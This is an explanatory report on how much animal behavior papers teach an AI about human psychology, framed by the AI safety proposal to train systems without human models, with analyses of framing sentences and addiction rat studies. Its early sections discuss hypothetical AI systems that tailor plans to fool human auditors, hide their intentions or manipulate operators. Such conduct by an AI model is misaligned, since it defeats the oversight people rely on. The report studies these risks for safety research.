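# Statements About Humans in Animal Behavior Papers, and How Much They Teach an AI About Human Psychology

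## Why keep an AI ignorant of human psychology, and what animal papers say about people

Laboratory research on animal behavior relies heavily on rats and mice, with a smaller literature on monkeys and apes. The scientists who publish it often explain its value by what it could mean for people. For example, they treat a rat that keeps pressing a lever for cocaine as a model of a person with an addiction, and a mouse that stays close to the walls of a box as a model of an anxious patient.

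A few researchers in AI safety, the field that works on keeping AI systems from doing harm, have proposed building systems that never learn how people think. Such a system would still have to learn science, so its developers would have to find scientific text that doesn't also teach psychology. Physics papers are easy to classify, but animal behavior papers are harder because of their remarks about people. A paper on rats may open with the number of people who suffer from depression and close with advice to psychiatrists.

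One hopeful view is that animal behavior papers teach an AI about human psychology almost entirely through their sentences about humans, rather than their animal data. If so, a developer could delete those sentences and keep the data. Whether that would work depends on how scientists write, how machines learn, and, more than one might expect, which sentences count as being about humans.

### The proposal to avoid human models

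A *human model* is whatever in an AI system lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or do. Ramana Kumar, of the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, wrote *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They used the term mainly for models that a system learns from people's stated preferences, behavior or approval, and they asked safety researchers to put more work into designs without such models. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work. Almost all the engineering research on making AGI safe instead tried to teach the system what people want.

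Their first main reason is that a human model makes audits less reliable. Suppose engineers ask an AGI to design the mass transit system of a new city, try it on made-up city data, and find its plans convincing. If the system has no human model, a convincing plan is fair evidence of a good plan, because the system had only its knowledge of transit to work from. If it does have a human model, it could have made the plan convincing by fitting it to what human inspectors tend to approve. The inspectors' approval is then a weaker check, because the system could in effect prepare for it. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a student who learns the material with one who learns from past exam papers, whose marks become a worse measure of subject knowledge as they rise. They explain this using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The more mutual information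 there is between a system's outputs and the auditors' judgment, the less independent the audit is.

They admit that leaving out the human model does not completely solve this problem. If engineers reject odd-looking plans and rebuild the system, over many rounds they will favor versions that happen to fool them. But this selection happens only once per rebuild, whereas a system with a human model can tune its answers to human approval all the time.

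The other main reason is the risk of manipulation. A system can more easily hide its intentions, break into a computer or talk its operators into something if it can predict their mistakes. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," Kumar and Garrabrant write, and they fear that an ordinary programming error could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. They also raise more speculative worries, for instance that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. None of this rests on experiments, and they say the arguments are not meant to be decisive.

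They also concede that even a task that seems unrelated to people reveals a little about the people who set it. Transit systems exist to carry people, and a puzzle contains traces of whoever made it. They think a system trained in a virtual world is much less likely to acquire a model of humans than one trained on human text and video. Scientific text, including animal papers, falls somewhere between, because people wrote all of it for other people, but most of it is about something else.

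Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, described a version of the idea called "STEM AI" in 2020. Developers would train the system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure it thinks about nothing else. The drawback, in Hubinger's view, is that a system that must never think about people cannot help make later systems safe for them.

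Martin Skladany, a law professor, makes a narrower proposal in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, an essay in the magazine Noema. He asks lawmakers to ban behavioral economics and neuroscience from AI training data, and calls such bans "datarails". His list includes loss aversion (the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain), herd behavior and anchoring, along with research on how rewards, punishments and time pressure affect decisions. He fears that chatbots will manipulate consumers and voters, but would make exceptions for some specialized medical and educational systems.

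Skladany does not discuss animal research, but one of his examples of exploitation is the video game that hands out bonuses at unpredictable intervals. Psychologists worked out the effects of unpredictable rewards on rats and pigeons long before game designers used them. If a ban removed research on human reward but let the pigeon papers through, an AI able to make the connection could still learn a good part of the subject. He acknowledges a larger gap, since an AI might discover the same human weaknesses just from the way people talk to one another, but he still thinks the ban is worth having.

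Filtering training text is already an ordinary safety measure for other kinds of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as effective against some unwanted capabilities, and gives virology papers as an example of text that could make a model more helpful in dangerous biology. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* is more cautious, because training sets are so large that developers can hardly be sure they have caught everything. Human psychology is probably harder to filter out completely than virology, because writing on other subjects is more likely to reveal it incidentally.

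### What Shah and Christiano objected

On 28 February 2021 Garrabrant debated the question with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Rob Bensinger (2021) published the edited transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. By then Garrabrant thought the 2019 essay had left out his best reason, which concerns what an overseer can see. He thought that after twenty years of hard work people might be able to look inside a machine and tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans. But he saw no hope of telling a machine that models people to help them from one that models people to trick them. On this view, it is far easier to forbid all thinking about people than to allow only the good kind.

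Shah accepted that modeling people is close to manipulating them. His main objection was that a ban on human models rules out one of the best safety tools available, having people supervise how a system reasons as well as what it concludes, because a system supervised that way will learn about its supervisors. He also objected that a system without human models would be bad at many jobs people want done. Steve Byrnes, from the audience, added that such a system looked uncompetitive and seemed unable to help much with the wider safety problem. Kumar and Garrabrant had already listed usefulness among the difficulties with avoiding human models in 2019.

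On usefulness, Garrabrant saw a small but real probability that a machine confined to physics could be enough to bring the world through safely, perhaps by inventing a way to scan brains, and he thought that justified some research. On supervision, he replied that the two approaches carry different risks. A machine that has to discover for itself how to reason may reason in ways that people cannot follow, while one that learns to reason from people may be impossible to police for manipulation. He did not claim to know which risk was greater. He was satisfied with neither approach, and since nearly everyone was working on the one that learns from people, he wanted the other explored too.

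Shah began the conversation thinking that the task decides how much a system learns about people and that the source of the feedback hardly matters. He came to agree that feedback on reasoning brings in human information of its own. He guessed that it might multiply the total by ten for a physics system and add one percent for a sales or marketing system. He said at once that he had made the ten up, and neither number is evidence, but the contrast is sound because the same feedback adds proportionally far more to a system that knows little about people than to one that knows a lot.

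He remained unconvinced and would not put resources into avoiding human models. He thought the supervised approach was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He did favor steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. The two men's underlying disagreement was about how good human oversight of machines will become, which filtering text cannot settle.

Paul Christiano, who devised one of the supervised methods under discussion, raised a different objection in June 2021. He did not want safety to depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable learner, which computer security people call security through obscurity. He also expected some information to leak whatever the developers did. Tools, buildings and documents all contain hints about how their makers categorize the world, and a system can use those hints.

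Garrabrant had in effect conceded part of this in February, when he said he did not want the arrangement to last forever. Shah had pressed the same weakness there. He mostly believed that ignorance of humans would protect people from a system somewhat smarter than they are, but a vastly smarter one might go looking for resources, find humans in the outside world and learn about them very fast. So a defender of the proposal has to present it as a way through an early and dangerous period. The defender can add that people would also inspect the system's thinking, as Garrabrant and Hubinger both wanted. That is a fair reply as far as it goes, though it weakens the case for any particular filter. Deleting sentences from a rat paper changes what a system can read directly, but does much less to limit what a clever system can infer.

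### Leakage depends on the rest of the training text

*Leakage* is the improvement in a system's predictions about people that comes from training on text meant to be about something else. For example, if a system reads ten thousand papers on rats and gets better at predicting how a frightened person will behave, that improvement is leakage. Frequent use of the word "patient" in those papers doesn't count as leakage if the system's predictions don't improve.

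Under this definition, a paper's leakage depends on what else the system has read, and other reading can increase or decrease it.

How much an animal paper teaches an AI about people depends on what else the AI has read. A system trained on most of the internet has already seen countless gamblers, mothers and lonely teenagers described by people who knew them. A sentence in an animal paper about the prevalence of problem gambling adds almost nothing to what that system knows, but only because it already has a rich model of humans. For a system trained only on physics, chemistry and animal behavior, the same sentence may be one of a few thousand it ever reads about people, and it could matter a good deal.

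Other text can also make an animal result *more* informative. Suppose one paper reports that rats that grew up alone take worse risks than rats raised in a group. A system that doesn't know how rats compare with people would learn only about rats from this. Now suppose a textbook elsewhere in the training set says that rats and people respond to this kind of test in much the same way. That sentence is a *bridging statement*, one that links an animal measure to a human trait so that facts about one become evidence about the other. Although it doesn't mention loneliness, combining it with the rat paper yields a prediction about lonely people that neither text contained. A capable system might not need the textbook. It would know from general biology that humans are mammals, with brains built on the same plan as a rat's, and could try the comparison itself. Christiano's worry about capable learners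 therefore applies to the animal data as much as to anything in the introduction.

Donald Hobson, speaking from the audience in Bensinger's transcript, came close to this when he suggested that mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts would be a better measure than plain mutual information. It would measure what a system's contents reveal about people beyond what the background already reveals. Garrabrant answered that the right concept probably had not been invented yet. A rougher method for training text is to hold the rest of the text fixed and measure what one batch of papers adds. The result may not hold if the rest of the text changes.

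### Six sentences from an invented abstract

The hopeful view needs a careful definition of "sentences about humans", and the example below shows why. The study and all its figures are invented. Each label names the relevant feature of the sentence before it.

1. Adults who were lonely as teenagers are twice as likely as others to develop a gambling problem. *(Human background fact)*
2. Finding out how early isolation changes decisions could help clinicians to protect young people at risk. *(Justifying statement)*
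3. We raised 24 rats alone and 24 in groups, then let each rat choose among four levers in a version of a card game that psychologists use with human gamblers. *(Human-derived design)*
4. The solitary rats chose the lever with large, rare rewards and long waiting penalties on 61 percent of trials, against 38 percent for the others. *(Measurement only)*
5. This compulsive-like choice persisted after we doubled the penalties. *(Borrowed vocabulary)*
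6. Loneliness in adolescence may therefore dull people's response to losses. *(Extrapolation)*

*Framing* means the sentences in an animal paper that are about humans. There are three kinds. A *justifying statement* says why an animal study matters for people. An *extrapolation* is a conclusion about humans drawn from the animals. A *human background fact* is a finding about people that an animal paper reports, such as how common a disorder is. A *stripped paper* omits all three and keeps the methods, measurements and results, which here are the sentences about the levers, the 61 percent and the doubled penalties.

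The three kinds of statement differ in how much they teach. The line about clinicians could teach a system little more than that clinicians look after young people and that someone suspects isolation changes decisions. Researchers write such sentences by habit, and a system that has read a few can hardly learn more from the rest. The extrapolation is more specific, but it may be false. Leakage is measured by improvement in predictions, so a system that learned a wrong conclusion about lonely teenagers would gain nothing and might predict worse than before. The gambling statistic, if it were a real finding, would come from studies of people, include a number, and directly answer a question about human behavior.

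Two features survive in the stripped paper. The first is *borrowed vocabulary*, meaning words for human mental states or diagnoses that name an animal measure, such as "anxiety-like" or, here, "compulsive-like". The experimenters saw a rat press the same lever after the penalty went up. "Compulsive" comes from psychiatry, and it groups the lever press with human behaviors such as repeated hand-washing and compulsive gambling. The word works as a small bridging statement for a system that has read about those behaviors elsewhere, but otherwise it is just a label for a pattern of presses. An editor could replace it with "persistent" without losing any data.

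A *human-derived design* is a task, criterion, drug or comparison group that an animal study takes from research on people. The four levers copy a card game, and deleting the words "that psychologists use with human gamblers" hides this origin but leaves the design intact. TheTASK sets large, rare rewards against long penalties because that conflict troubles human gamblers. A reader who met hundreds of such designs could notice which conflicts scientists keep returning to, and might guess that those conflicts matter to the scientists' own species. An editor can't remove this information without removing the experiment. It is the same leak that Kumar and Garrabrant saw in puzzles.

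If human background facts count as framing, then framing carries most of the human psychology in this abstract, by a wide margin. It includes the statistic and the prediction about losses, while the stripped version keeps only a suggestive adjective, a mention of a card game and some levers. If background facts don't count, the framing is only an empty remark about clinicians and a prediction that may be wrong. The statistic, which is the only measured fact about people, then stays in the text that a system would read, and the abstract counts against the hopeful view.

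For choosing training text, framing should be defined broadly, as every sentence about humans. A developer who wants a system to know little about people has to remove a statistic on teenage loneliness even when it appears in a rat paper, whatever the reason it was included. The narrow definition better fits the complaint that animal researchers exaggerate what their rat studies show about people, which isn't about such statistics. But under the broad definition, it is almost true by definition that framing contains most of the *explicit* human psychology. Any real discovery has to come from what a system can learn implicitly from the words, designs and data in the remaining text.

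### The claim as four premises

The hopeful view amounts to four separate premises, and evidence for one can leave another untouched.

1. Framing is plentiful in animal behavior papers.
2. Framing carries most of the human psychology that a system could learn from those papers.
3. What remains after its removal carries little.
4. Someone can separate the two without ruining the papers as science.

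Counting can show whether framing is plentiful, but not whether it contains most of the psychology. A field could fill its introductions with remarks about clinicians and teach a machine almost nothing, while a field that mentions people only once per paper could teach it more by giving a precise, true number each time. A developer can still use the count to see how much text there is to cut.

The premise that framing carries *most* of the information about people is separate from the premise that the remainder carries *little*, though they are easy to confuse because they look alike in a single abstract. Suppose a batch of full papers raises a system's score on questions about people by 20 points, and the same papers without framing raise it by 4. Framing then accounts for four fifths of the gain, but the remaining 4 points may still be more than a cautious developer will accept. If the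 full papers instead add half a point and the stripped ones nearly as much, framing accounts for hardly any of the gain, but the gain is too small to matter. Safety depends on the amount left over. Framing's share of the gain only shows whether deleting framing is an efficient way to reduce that amount.

Animal science and statements about humans look easy to separate in the invented abstract because each sentence contains only one or the other, except for the description of the levers, which mentions human gamblers. A real paper may give the dose of a drug and the reason people take it in the same clause, or name a behavioral test after the illness it is supposed to represent, so that every later mention of the test repeats the link. An ape study that compares its animals with children has human data in its results, and removing that data removes half the experiment. In cases like these,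 a developer has to choose between losing some of the animal science and letting some of the psychology through.

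## Counting statements about humans in animal papers

Nobody appears to have published a sentence-by-sentence count of framing in animal behavior papers. Most existing counts come from people who worry that the public mistakes mouse results for human ones. They have counted titles that leave out the animal, press releases that make a rat study sound like a study of people, and conclusions that go beyond the data. These counts help show how freely scientists and publicists generalize from animals to people, but none measures the share of a paper that is about humans.

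### Titles that leave out the mouse

The most useful figure for papers themselves comes from Alzheimer's research. Triunfol and Gouveia (2021), in *What's not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?*, collected 623 open-access papers from 2018 and 2019 that used mice to study the disease. They searched each title for "mouse", "mice", "murine", "rodent" or "animal", and 218 titles (35 percent) contained none of these words. Readers of medical journals take such a title as a claim about people, because they assume the subjects are human unless told otherwise.

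Triunfol and Gouveia then used a tracking service to find news stories about the papers. When a paper's title mentioned the animal, 46 percent of the headlines did too (398 of 862), compared with 10 percent (70 of 673) when the title left it out. Most of that gap comes from headlines that copied the titles. The website ALZFORUM lists new Alzheimer's papers under their original titles, and the service counted those listings as news. Once they excluded headlines identical to the titles, the figures were 20 percent and 14 percent. The remaining difference is statistically significant, though their test treated several headlines about one paper as independent.

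Papers that left out the mouse also attracted more tweets, an average of 18.8 against 9.7. Judging by the totals, these averages cover only papers tweeted at least once. Across all the papers the service tracked, the averages are about 12 and 5. The difference doesn't show that leaving out the mouse attracts readers, because scientists may leave it out more often when they have an exciting result, and the two researchers did not examine the papers closely enough to rule that out.

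Whether to name the species in the title seems to be mainly the authors' choice. Only 8 of the 156 journals with guidelines to check required it, and limits on title length did not explain the omissions.

The 35 percent figure has several weaknesses as a guide to framing. The database search excluded every paper whose record contained the word "patient" or "patients", which must have removed many papers with human framing in their abstracts. One of the two researchers also checked the papers without a mouse in the title by hand and removed those that used human samples, but nobody did the same for the papers with a mouse in the title. Doing so would have shrunk that group, so 35 percent may be too low for papers that used only mice. Triunfol works for Humane Society International, an animal protection organization, and the paper argues strongly that mouse models of Alzheimer's are poor stand-ins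 for the human disease. That argument affects how serious the omissions look, though not the count of titles.

A more basic problem is that leaving mice out of a title doesn't show how much of the paper is about people. "A new compound restores memory in Alzheimer's disease" implies a conclusion about patients without giving any fact about them, and a paper with "in mice" in its title may have an introduction entirely about patients and their families. A developer therefore can't use the proportion of titles that don't mention mice to estimate how much text there would be to delete.

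### Press releases measured against papers

A Cardiff University group (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined how claims about animals turn into claims about people. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* covers 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, of which 105 described research on animals, cells or computer simulations.

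The group sorted the main statement of each of those releases into one of three classes. An explicitly non-human statement shows that the subjects were not people, for instance by naming the rat. An explicitly human statement refers to people, as in "a pregnant woman's stress". An implicitly human statement falls between the two, as in "a pregnant mother's stress level affects the brain of her unborn baby", which a reader will take to be about women even though a rat can also be a pregnant mother.

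The researchers then looked for statements about human relevance in each paper's abstract and discussion. They counted a press release as exaggerated if it made a stronger claim about humans than the paper did. This happened in 38 of the 105 cases, or 36 percent. When a release was exaggerated, 86 percent of the resulting news stories were too, compared with 10 percent when it wasn't.

The 36 percent figure is a poor substitute for a count of framing in papers, because it measures how often press releases exaggerated relative to the papers they described. A paper that openly draws conclusions about people leaves the press office little to exaggerate, so a field with heavy framing in its papers could have a low exaggeration rate.

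The rate also varies with who writes the release. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) applied the same method to releases from eight prominent journals and found exaggerated human claims in only 11 percent of those about non-human research. They suggest that universities have more reason to hide their animal laboratories, which can attract protesters. In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) returned to the British universities for releases from 2014 and 2015, after most of them had promised to be more open about animal research, and found a rate of 21 percent. The lower rate fits that explanation, but part of the fall may be chance, because the margins of error for the two university samples overlap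 slightly (28 to 46 percent and 15 to 30 percent).

*Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention Highlighted in Google Health* (Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues, 2015) examined 130 items from the health section of Google News, 29 of which reported animal studies. Nearly half of those 29 headlines applied the result to people. The researchers could not tell whether journalists had added the claim about people or found it in the papers.

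| Study | Text examined | Sample | Feature counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triunfol and Gouveia | Titles of papers, 2018–19 | 623 | No mention of the animal | 35% |
| Sumner and colleagues (2014) | University press releases, 2011 | 105 | Stronger human claim than in the paper | 36% |
| Sumner and colleagues (2016) | Journal press releases, 2011 | 112 | Stronger human claim than in the paper | 11% |
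| Bratton and colleagues | University press releases, 2014–15 | 117 | Stronger human claim than in the paper | 21% |
| Haneef and colleagues | News headlines, 2013–14 | 29 | Animal result applied to people | 48% |

Only the figure from Triunfol and Gouveia describes papers, and it covers nothing beyond their titles.

### Framing without spin

Researchers who study misleading scientific writing use the word *spin* for interpretation that the evidence doesn't support. A rash conclusion about people is both spin and framing, but a paper can have a lot of one and none of the other.

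A review of research on pain in rodents shows the difference. Rats like to dig, and a rat in pain digs less. Experimenters can measure this by filling a tube with gravel and weighing what the rat pushes out. Zhang, Barakat and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of studies in which burrowing behaviour was assessed*, checked the abstracts of 48 such studies and found spin in only one, which had nothing to do with people. The experimenters in that study had concluded that burrowing was a suitable test for new painkillers, although some painkillers they tested had failed to restore it and they hadn't checked whether the drugs impaired movement.

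The review itself contains much framing that no spin checker would object to. It begins by describing chronic pain as a leading cause of disability. Later, Zhang and colleagues complain that most experiments used male rats, pointing out that women are more likely than men to have some kinds of chronic pain and feel it more intensely. They also make a bridging statement by comparing rats' burrowing to human "activities of daily living", a medical term for everyday tasks such as washing and dressing.

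A developer who wanted to keep a system from learning much about people would have to remove all of these statements, even though an editor who wanted honest science would leave them in. The well-supported statements are the greater concern for leakage, because a system that learns something true about pain in women will make better predictions about women.

### Why authors write about people

Animal papers include statements about humans partly because scientific guidelines encourage them. ARRIVE is a checklist of what a paper on live animals should report, and by 2020 more than a thousand journals recommended it. *Reporting animal research* (Percie du Sert, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2020) explains the revised version, ARRIVE 2.0. Under item 12b, authors should explain why their species and model suit the aims of the study and, "where appropriate, the relevance to human biology". Under item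 18, they should comment on whether the findings are likely to apply to other species or conditions, including humans where appropriate.

The advice on item 12b is quite detailed for studies that model a human disease. Authors can explain how closely the animals' condition resembles the illness, whether the animals respond to drugs that work in patients, and how their age, sex and health match those of people with the disease. Anyone who follows this advice will write bridging statements and probably need human background facts to support them. In one passage that Percie du Sert and colleagues offer as a good example, the writers justify a new animal model by pointing out that elderly male patients often have both low testosterone and metabolic syndrome, a group of conditions that raises the risk of heart disease.

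But ARRIVE can't be the main cause. Both items fall outside the "Essential 10", the checklist's minimum requirements, and a study of how crows hide food can leave people out because the items apply only "where appropriate". Many authors also don't claim to follow the checklist. Of the burrowing studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, all from after 2010, only 26 percent reported following ARRIVE, and only two supplied the completed checklist.

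Funding gives authors a more direct reason to mention humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, requires grant applicants to explain in up to three sentences how their project is relevant to public health. A scientist who has written those sentences for a grant application can easily reuse them in the paper.

The NIH is also moving away from animal research. In April 2025 it announced that it would prioritize human-based methods, such as tissue grown from human cells and computer models. In July it said that it would stop issuing funding calls limited to animal models. The effect on framing is hard to predict. Fewer animal papers would mean less framing in total, but scientists who still want to use rats now have to explain what rats add to human data, and that explanation is about humans. The policy may also lead to more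 papers that combine rat and human experiments. Some of the facts about people in those papers would be results, so they would remain if the framing were deleted.

Authors may also hope that a human angle will attract attention, although the evidence that it does is mixed. In the Alzheimer's sample, papers that left the mouse out of their titles led to an average of 3.9 news stories each, against 3.0 for papers that named it. But when Sumner and colleagues compared press releases on non-human research, 50 percent of the exaggerated releases and 43 percent of the others led to at least one story, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues got a similar result. These comparisons were not experiments, and authors can act on a belief about publicity even if it is false. Triunfol and Gouveia also suggest that some scientists are so used to the mouse as a small stand-in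 for a human that they no longer think to mention it.

### A count by sentence

To measure framing directly, researchers would need to read a random sample of papers from each field in full. They should count statements about humans in the title, abstract, main text and figure captions, and separately in the reference list, because a rat paper may cite dozens of human studies whose titles state their findings.

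Coders would give each sentence one of four labels: justifying statement, extrapolation, human background fact, or none of these. They would split any sentence that is only partly about people and label each part. They would also mark borrowed vocabulary and human-derived designs but leave them out of the framing total, because both remain in a stripped paper.

A sentence such as "early isolation increases risky choice" could be about rats, people or mammals in general. Coders who have to choose will guess differently, so it would be better to mark the species as unstated, as in the press release studies, and report how many such sentences there are.

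Two people should label the sentences independently, because the boundaries are uncertain, and should then calculate how well they agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each sort 200 sentences into framing and other text. They both call 30 sentences framing and 150 other text, and they disagree about the remaining 20, with each coder calling 10 of those framing. They agree on 180 of 200 sentences, or 0.90. Each coder labeled 40 sentences, or a fifth, as framing, so by chance they would both choose framing 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time and both choose other text 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Much of the 90 percent agreement arises because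 most sentences are obviously about rats and therefore easy to label as other text.

A kappa of 0.69 would be close to the 0.65 that Haneef and colleagues reported for spin in the news. Sumner and colleagues reached 0.88 for university releases, but that figure is an average over their whole coding protocol, and agreement on implicitly human statements may have been lower.

The disagreements are useful because they give a range for the amount of framing. In the example, both coders call 30 sentences framing and they disagree about another 20. Framing therefore makes up between 15 and 25 percent of sentences, depending on how strict the definition is. A cautious developer would delete all 50 sentences.

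The share of words gives a better idea of how much text a filter would remove. The invented abstract about lonely rats and gambling can serve as a small test:

- The statistic about lonely teenagers takes 17 words.
- The remark about helping clinicians takes 16.
- The conclusion about people's response to losses takes 10.
- The three sentences about the experiment take 64.

Framing makes up 43 of the 107 words, or 40 percent, and three of the six sentences, or 50 percent. The description of the levers ends with the words "that psychologists use with human gamblers", which are also about people. Because the text is so short, splitting that sentence and counting those six words as framing would raise the share of words from 40 to 46 percent.

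A whole paper would normally have a much lower share than its abstract, because most of it is methods and results. If the full report of the rat study ran to 6,000 words and 600 of them were framing, the share would be 10 percent. Anyone publishing such a count should therefore report abstracts and full papers separately. The distinction also matters for training text, because for many papers only the abstract is free to read.

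### What automatic measures can and cannot find

Careful reading takes a long time. The journal study by Sumner and colleagues took about 700 working days to cover 534 sets of papers, press releases and news stories. A developer with hundreds of thousands of animal papers would have to automate most of the work.

Subject headings, the standard index terms already attached to articles in the medical database PubMed, are the easiest aid to counting. Weber (2013), in *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, used them to sort 20 million articles by whether they concerned animals, cells and molecules, humans, or some combination. Of these articles, 9.4 percent had only animal headings, 3.1 percent had animal and human headings but no cell headings, and nearly 19 percent had none of these headings. By Weber's totals, about a quarter of all articles with an animal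 heading also had a human one, though "animal" here includes every complex organism except people, even plants.

Weber's method gives an article the same position whether it has one human heading or ten. *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, by Hutchins and colleagues (2019), uses fractions instead. An article with three animal headings, one human heading and one cell heading would score 60 percent animal, 20 percent human and 20 percent cell. These fractional scores matched the judgments of human readers better than the all-or-nothing version did.

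Neither method can find framing, because the headings describe an article as a whole. A human heading usually means that the study involved people or human tissue, so a rat paper with two pages on depressed patients may well not have one. A heading like "Depression" counts toward none of the three groups, because it belongs to the index's separate psychology branch. The headings can pick out papers that probably have human data in their results, such as comparisons of apes with children. Those papers need separate treatment anyway.

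Myra Cheng and colleagues designed AnthroScore, published in 2024, to measure how far a text treats a non-human thing as a person, mainly in writing about technology. For each sentence, the program hides the name of the thing and uses a language model to estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of human pronouns, such as "he" and "she", and the probability of "it" and its forms, so it is above zero when a human pronoun fits better. With "the rat" hidden, "the rat gave up hope" should score higher than "the rat weighed 300 grams".

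That could help to find borrowed vocabulary, but it would miss most framing. "One in ten adults has an anxiety disorder" contains no animal to hide, so there is nothing to score. Scoring is also harder for animals than for software because animals have sexes. "She" fits well in a sentence about a mother rat nursing her pups, so a high score there may show only that the rat is female.

A language model could also label sentences directly, using the human coders' definitions. This is the most promising automatic method because the model can recognize a fact about people however the author phrases it. Its labels would still need checking against a hand-coded sample. The useful measure is the proportion of framing sentences it identifies, calculated separately for each kind, since it might identify every remark about clinicians and miss the statistics. Overall accuracy would be the wrong test,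 because if a tenth of all sentences are framing, a program that never marks anything is right 90 percent of the time.

Like people, the model would probably have the most trouble with sentences that don't name a species. Showing it the surrounding paragraph would help with some of these. Running the same model twice would not replace a second coder, because both runs are likely to make the same mistakes.

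### Word share and leakage

Even a perfect count would not measure leakage, partly because papers repeat the same facts. If two hundred papers on depression open with the same estimate of how many people have the disorder, a word count includes that estimate two hundred times, but an AI has only one fact to learn from it.

It also matters whether the statements are true, which a word count doesn't measure. In *Clinical impact of high-profile animal-based research reported in the UK national press*, Bailey and Balls (2020) followed up 27 medical "breakthroughs" from animal research that British newspapers had reported in 1995. More than twenty years later, they judged 20 to be failures and only one a clear success. Bailey works for Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal experiments. Most of the cases were drugs and other treatments, so they give no failure rate for claims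 about human psychology, but they do show how often a confident extrapolation from animals can turn out wrong.

A word count also gives a value of zero to everything outside the framing, including borrowed vocabulary such as "compulsive-like". Counting the distinct facts about people in a set of papers would be more informative than measuring the share of words about people. But it would also miss what a system might work out about people from the findings about rats, because nobody can list those inferences in advance.

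## Addiction: rats that press a lever for drugs

In one influential line of addiction research, scientists looked for rat behaviors that match the symptoms psychiatrists use to diagnose addiction in people. An editor could delete every sentence about people from these papers but would have to keep the descriptions of those behaviors, because the experiments consist of measuring them.

### How a rat takes cocaine

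An experimenter implants a thin tube, called a catheter, in one of the rat's veins and lets the animal recover for about a week. The rat then spends part of each day in a box with a lever, or with a hole it can poke its nose into. Each press or poke can trigger an infusion, a dose of the drug delivered through the catheter. Researchers call this *drug self-administration* because the rat's behavior determines how much it gets.

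The *schedule* is the rule that links presses to infusions. In *Single-nucleus genomics in outbred rats with divergent cocaine addiction-like behaviors reveals changes*, rats began on the simplest schedule, in which each press delivered one infusion of 0.5 milligrams of cocaine per kilogram of body weight. They had ten two-hour sessions, then fourteen six-hour sessions. According to Oxford University Press's *Animal Models of Compulsive Cocaine Use*, a textbook supplement, rats with six hours of access a day gradually increase their intake, while rats with one hour a day hold steady.

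To find out how hard a rat will work, experimenters switch to a *progressive ratio*, in which each infusion requires more presses than the last. The requirement might rise from 1 press to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. A rat that presses 16 times for one infusion but gives up before reaching 32 for the next has a *breakpoint* of 16.

A rat that presses for cocaine isn't necessarily addicted, just as many people use cocaine without becoming dependent on it. Researchers studying addiction need a way to tell addicted users from the rest.

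### Three symptoms as rat tests

Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza (2004), in *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat*, took their method from psychiatry. They let rats poke for cocaine for about three months, when most animal studies lasted 10 to 30 days. They then adapted three criteria from DSM-IV, the edition of the American diagnostic manual in use at the time:

- **Seeking when no drug is available.** The researchers counted pokes during periods when a signal showed that no cocaine would come. This represents a person's inability to leave a drug alone.
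- **Effort.** They measured each rat's breakpoint, which represents unusually strong motivation.
- **Persistence despite punishment.** They gave the rat an electric shock to the feet along with its cocaine and counted how many infusions it still took. This represents continued use despite harm.

The experimenters also tested for relapse. They gave each rat a dose of cocaine after five days without it and counted how often the rat poked for more. They compared the 40 percent of rats that poked most with the 40 percent that poked least. Over the three months, the first group had increasingly sought cocaine when none was available and taken it despite shocks, while the second group had not. The first group also had higher breakpoints.

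CBS News reported in *Rats On Drugs* that 17 percent of the rats met all three criteria, and that Piazza compared this with the roughly 15 percent of human cocaine users who become addicted. The match is less impressive than it looks because whether a rat meets a criterion depends on how it scores relative to the other rats.

In a later experiment, reported in *Fluorodeoxyglucose-Positron Emission Tomography in Rats with Prolonged Cocaine Self-Administration*, a rat met each of three criteria if it scored above the 60th percentile of its group. About 40 percent of the rats therefore had to meet each criterion, however they behaved. If the three scores were unrelated, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 percent of rats would meet all three. If the scores rose and fell together perfectly, 40 percent would. In fact, 8 of 43 rats (19 percent) did, which suggests that rats with a high score on one test tend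 to have high scores on the others. That is a finding about rats, but the 19 percent also depends on the cut-off. An alcohol version of the model, described in *A preclinical model for identifying rats at risk of alcohol use disorder*, used the 66th percentile, which changes the 6.4 and 40 percent to about 4 and 34 percent.

Jadhav, Boury Jamot and colleagues, including Deroche-Gamonet and Belin, acknowledged in *Addicted or not?* (2021) that the usual classification gives as much weight to a rat's group as to the rat itself.

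*Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits* provides some evidence on the other side. It used a statistical method that looks for natural groups in the scores instead of a fixed percentile, and 18 percent of rats fell into the group that sought cocaine most persistently despite shocks. But a stronger or weaker shock might have given a different share.

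Even if the match is partly an accident, a system could use the 17 percent figure to predict what share of human cocaine users become addicted. Its prediction would be nearly right, and the improvement would count as leakage.

### The abstract with its framing marked

The abstract of the 2004 paper has four sentences and 96 words. The table shows the counting scheme's labels for these sentences, in a strict and a broad version. The count is original to this report, and no second coder has checked it.

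| Part of the abstract | Words | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
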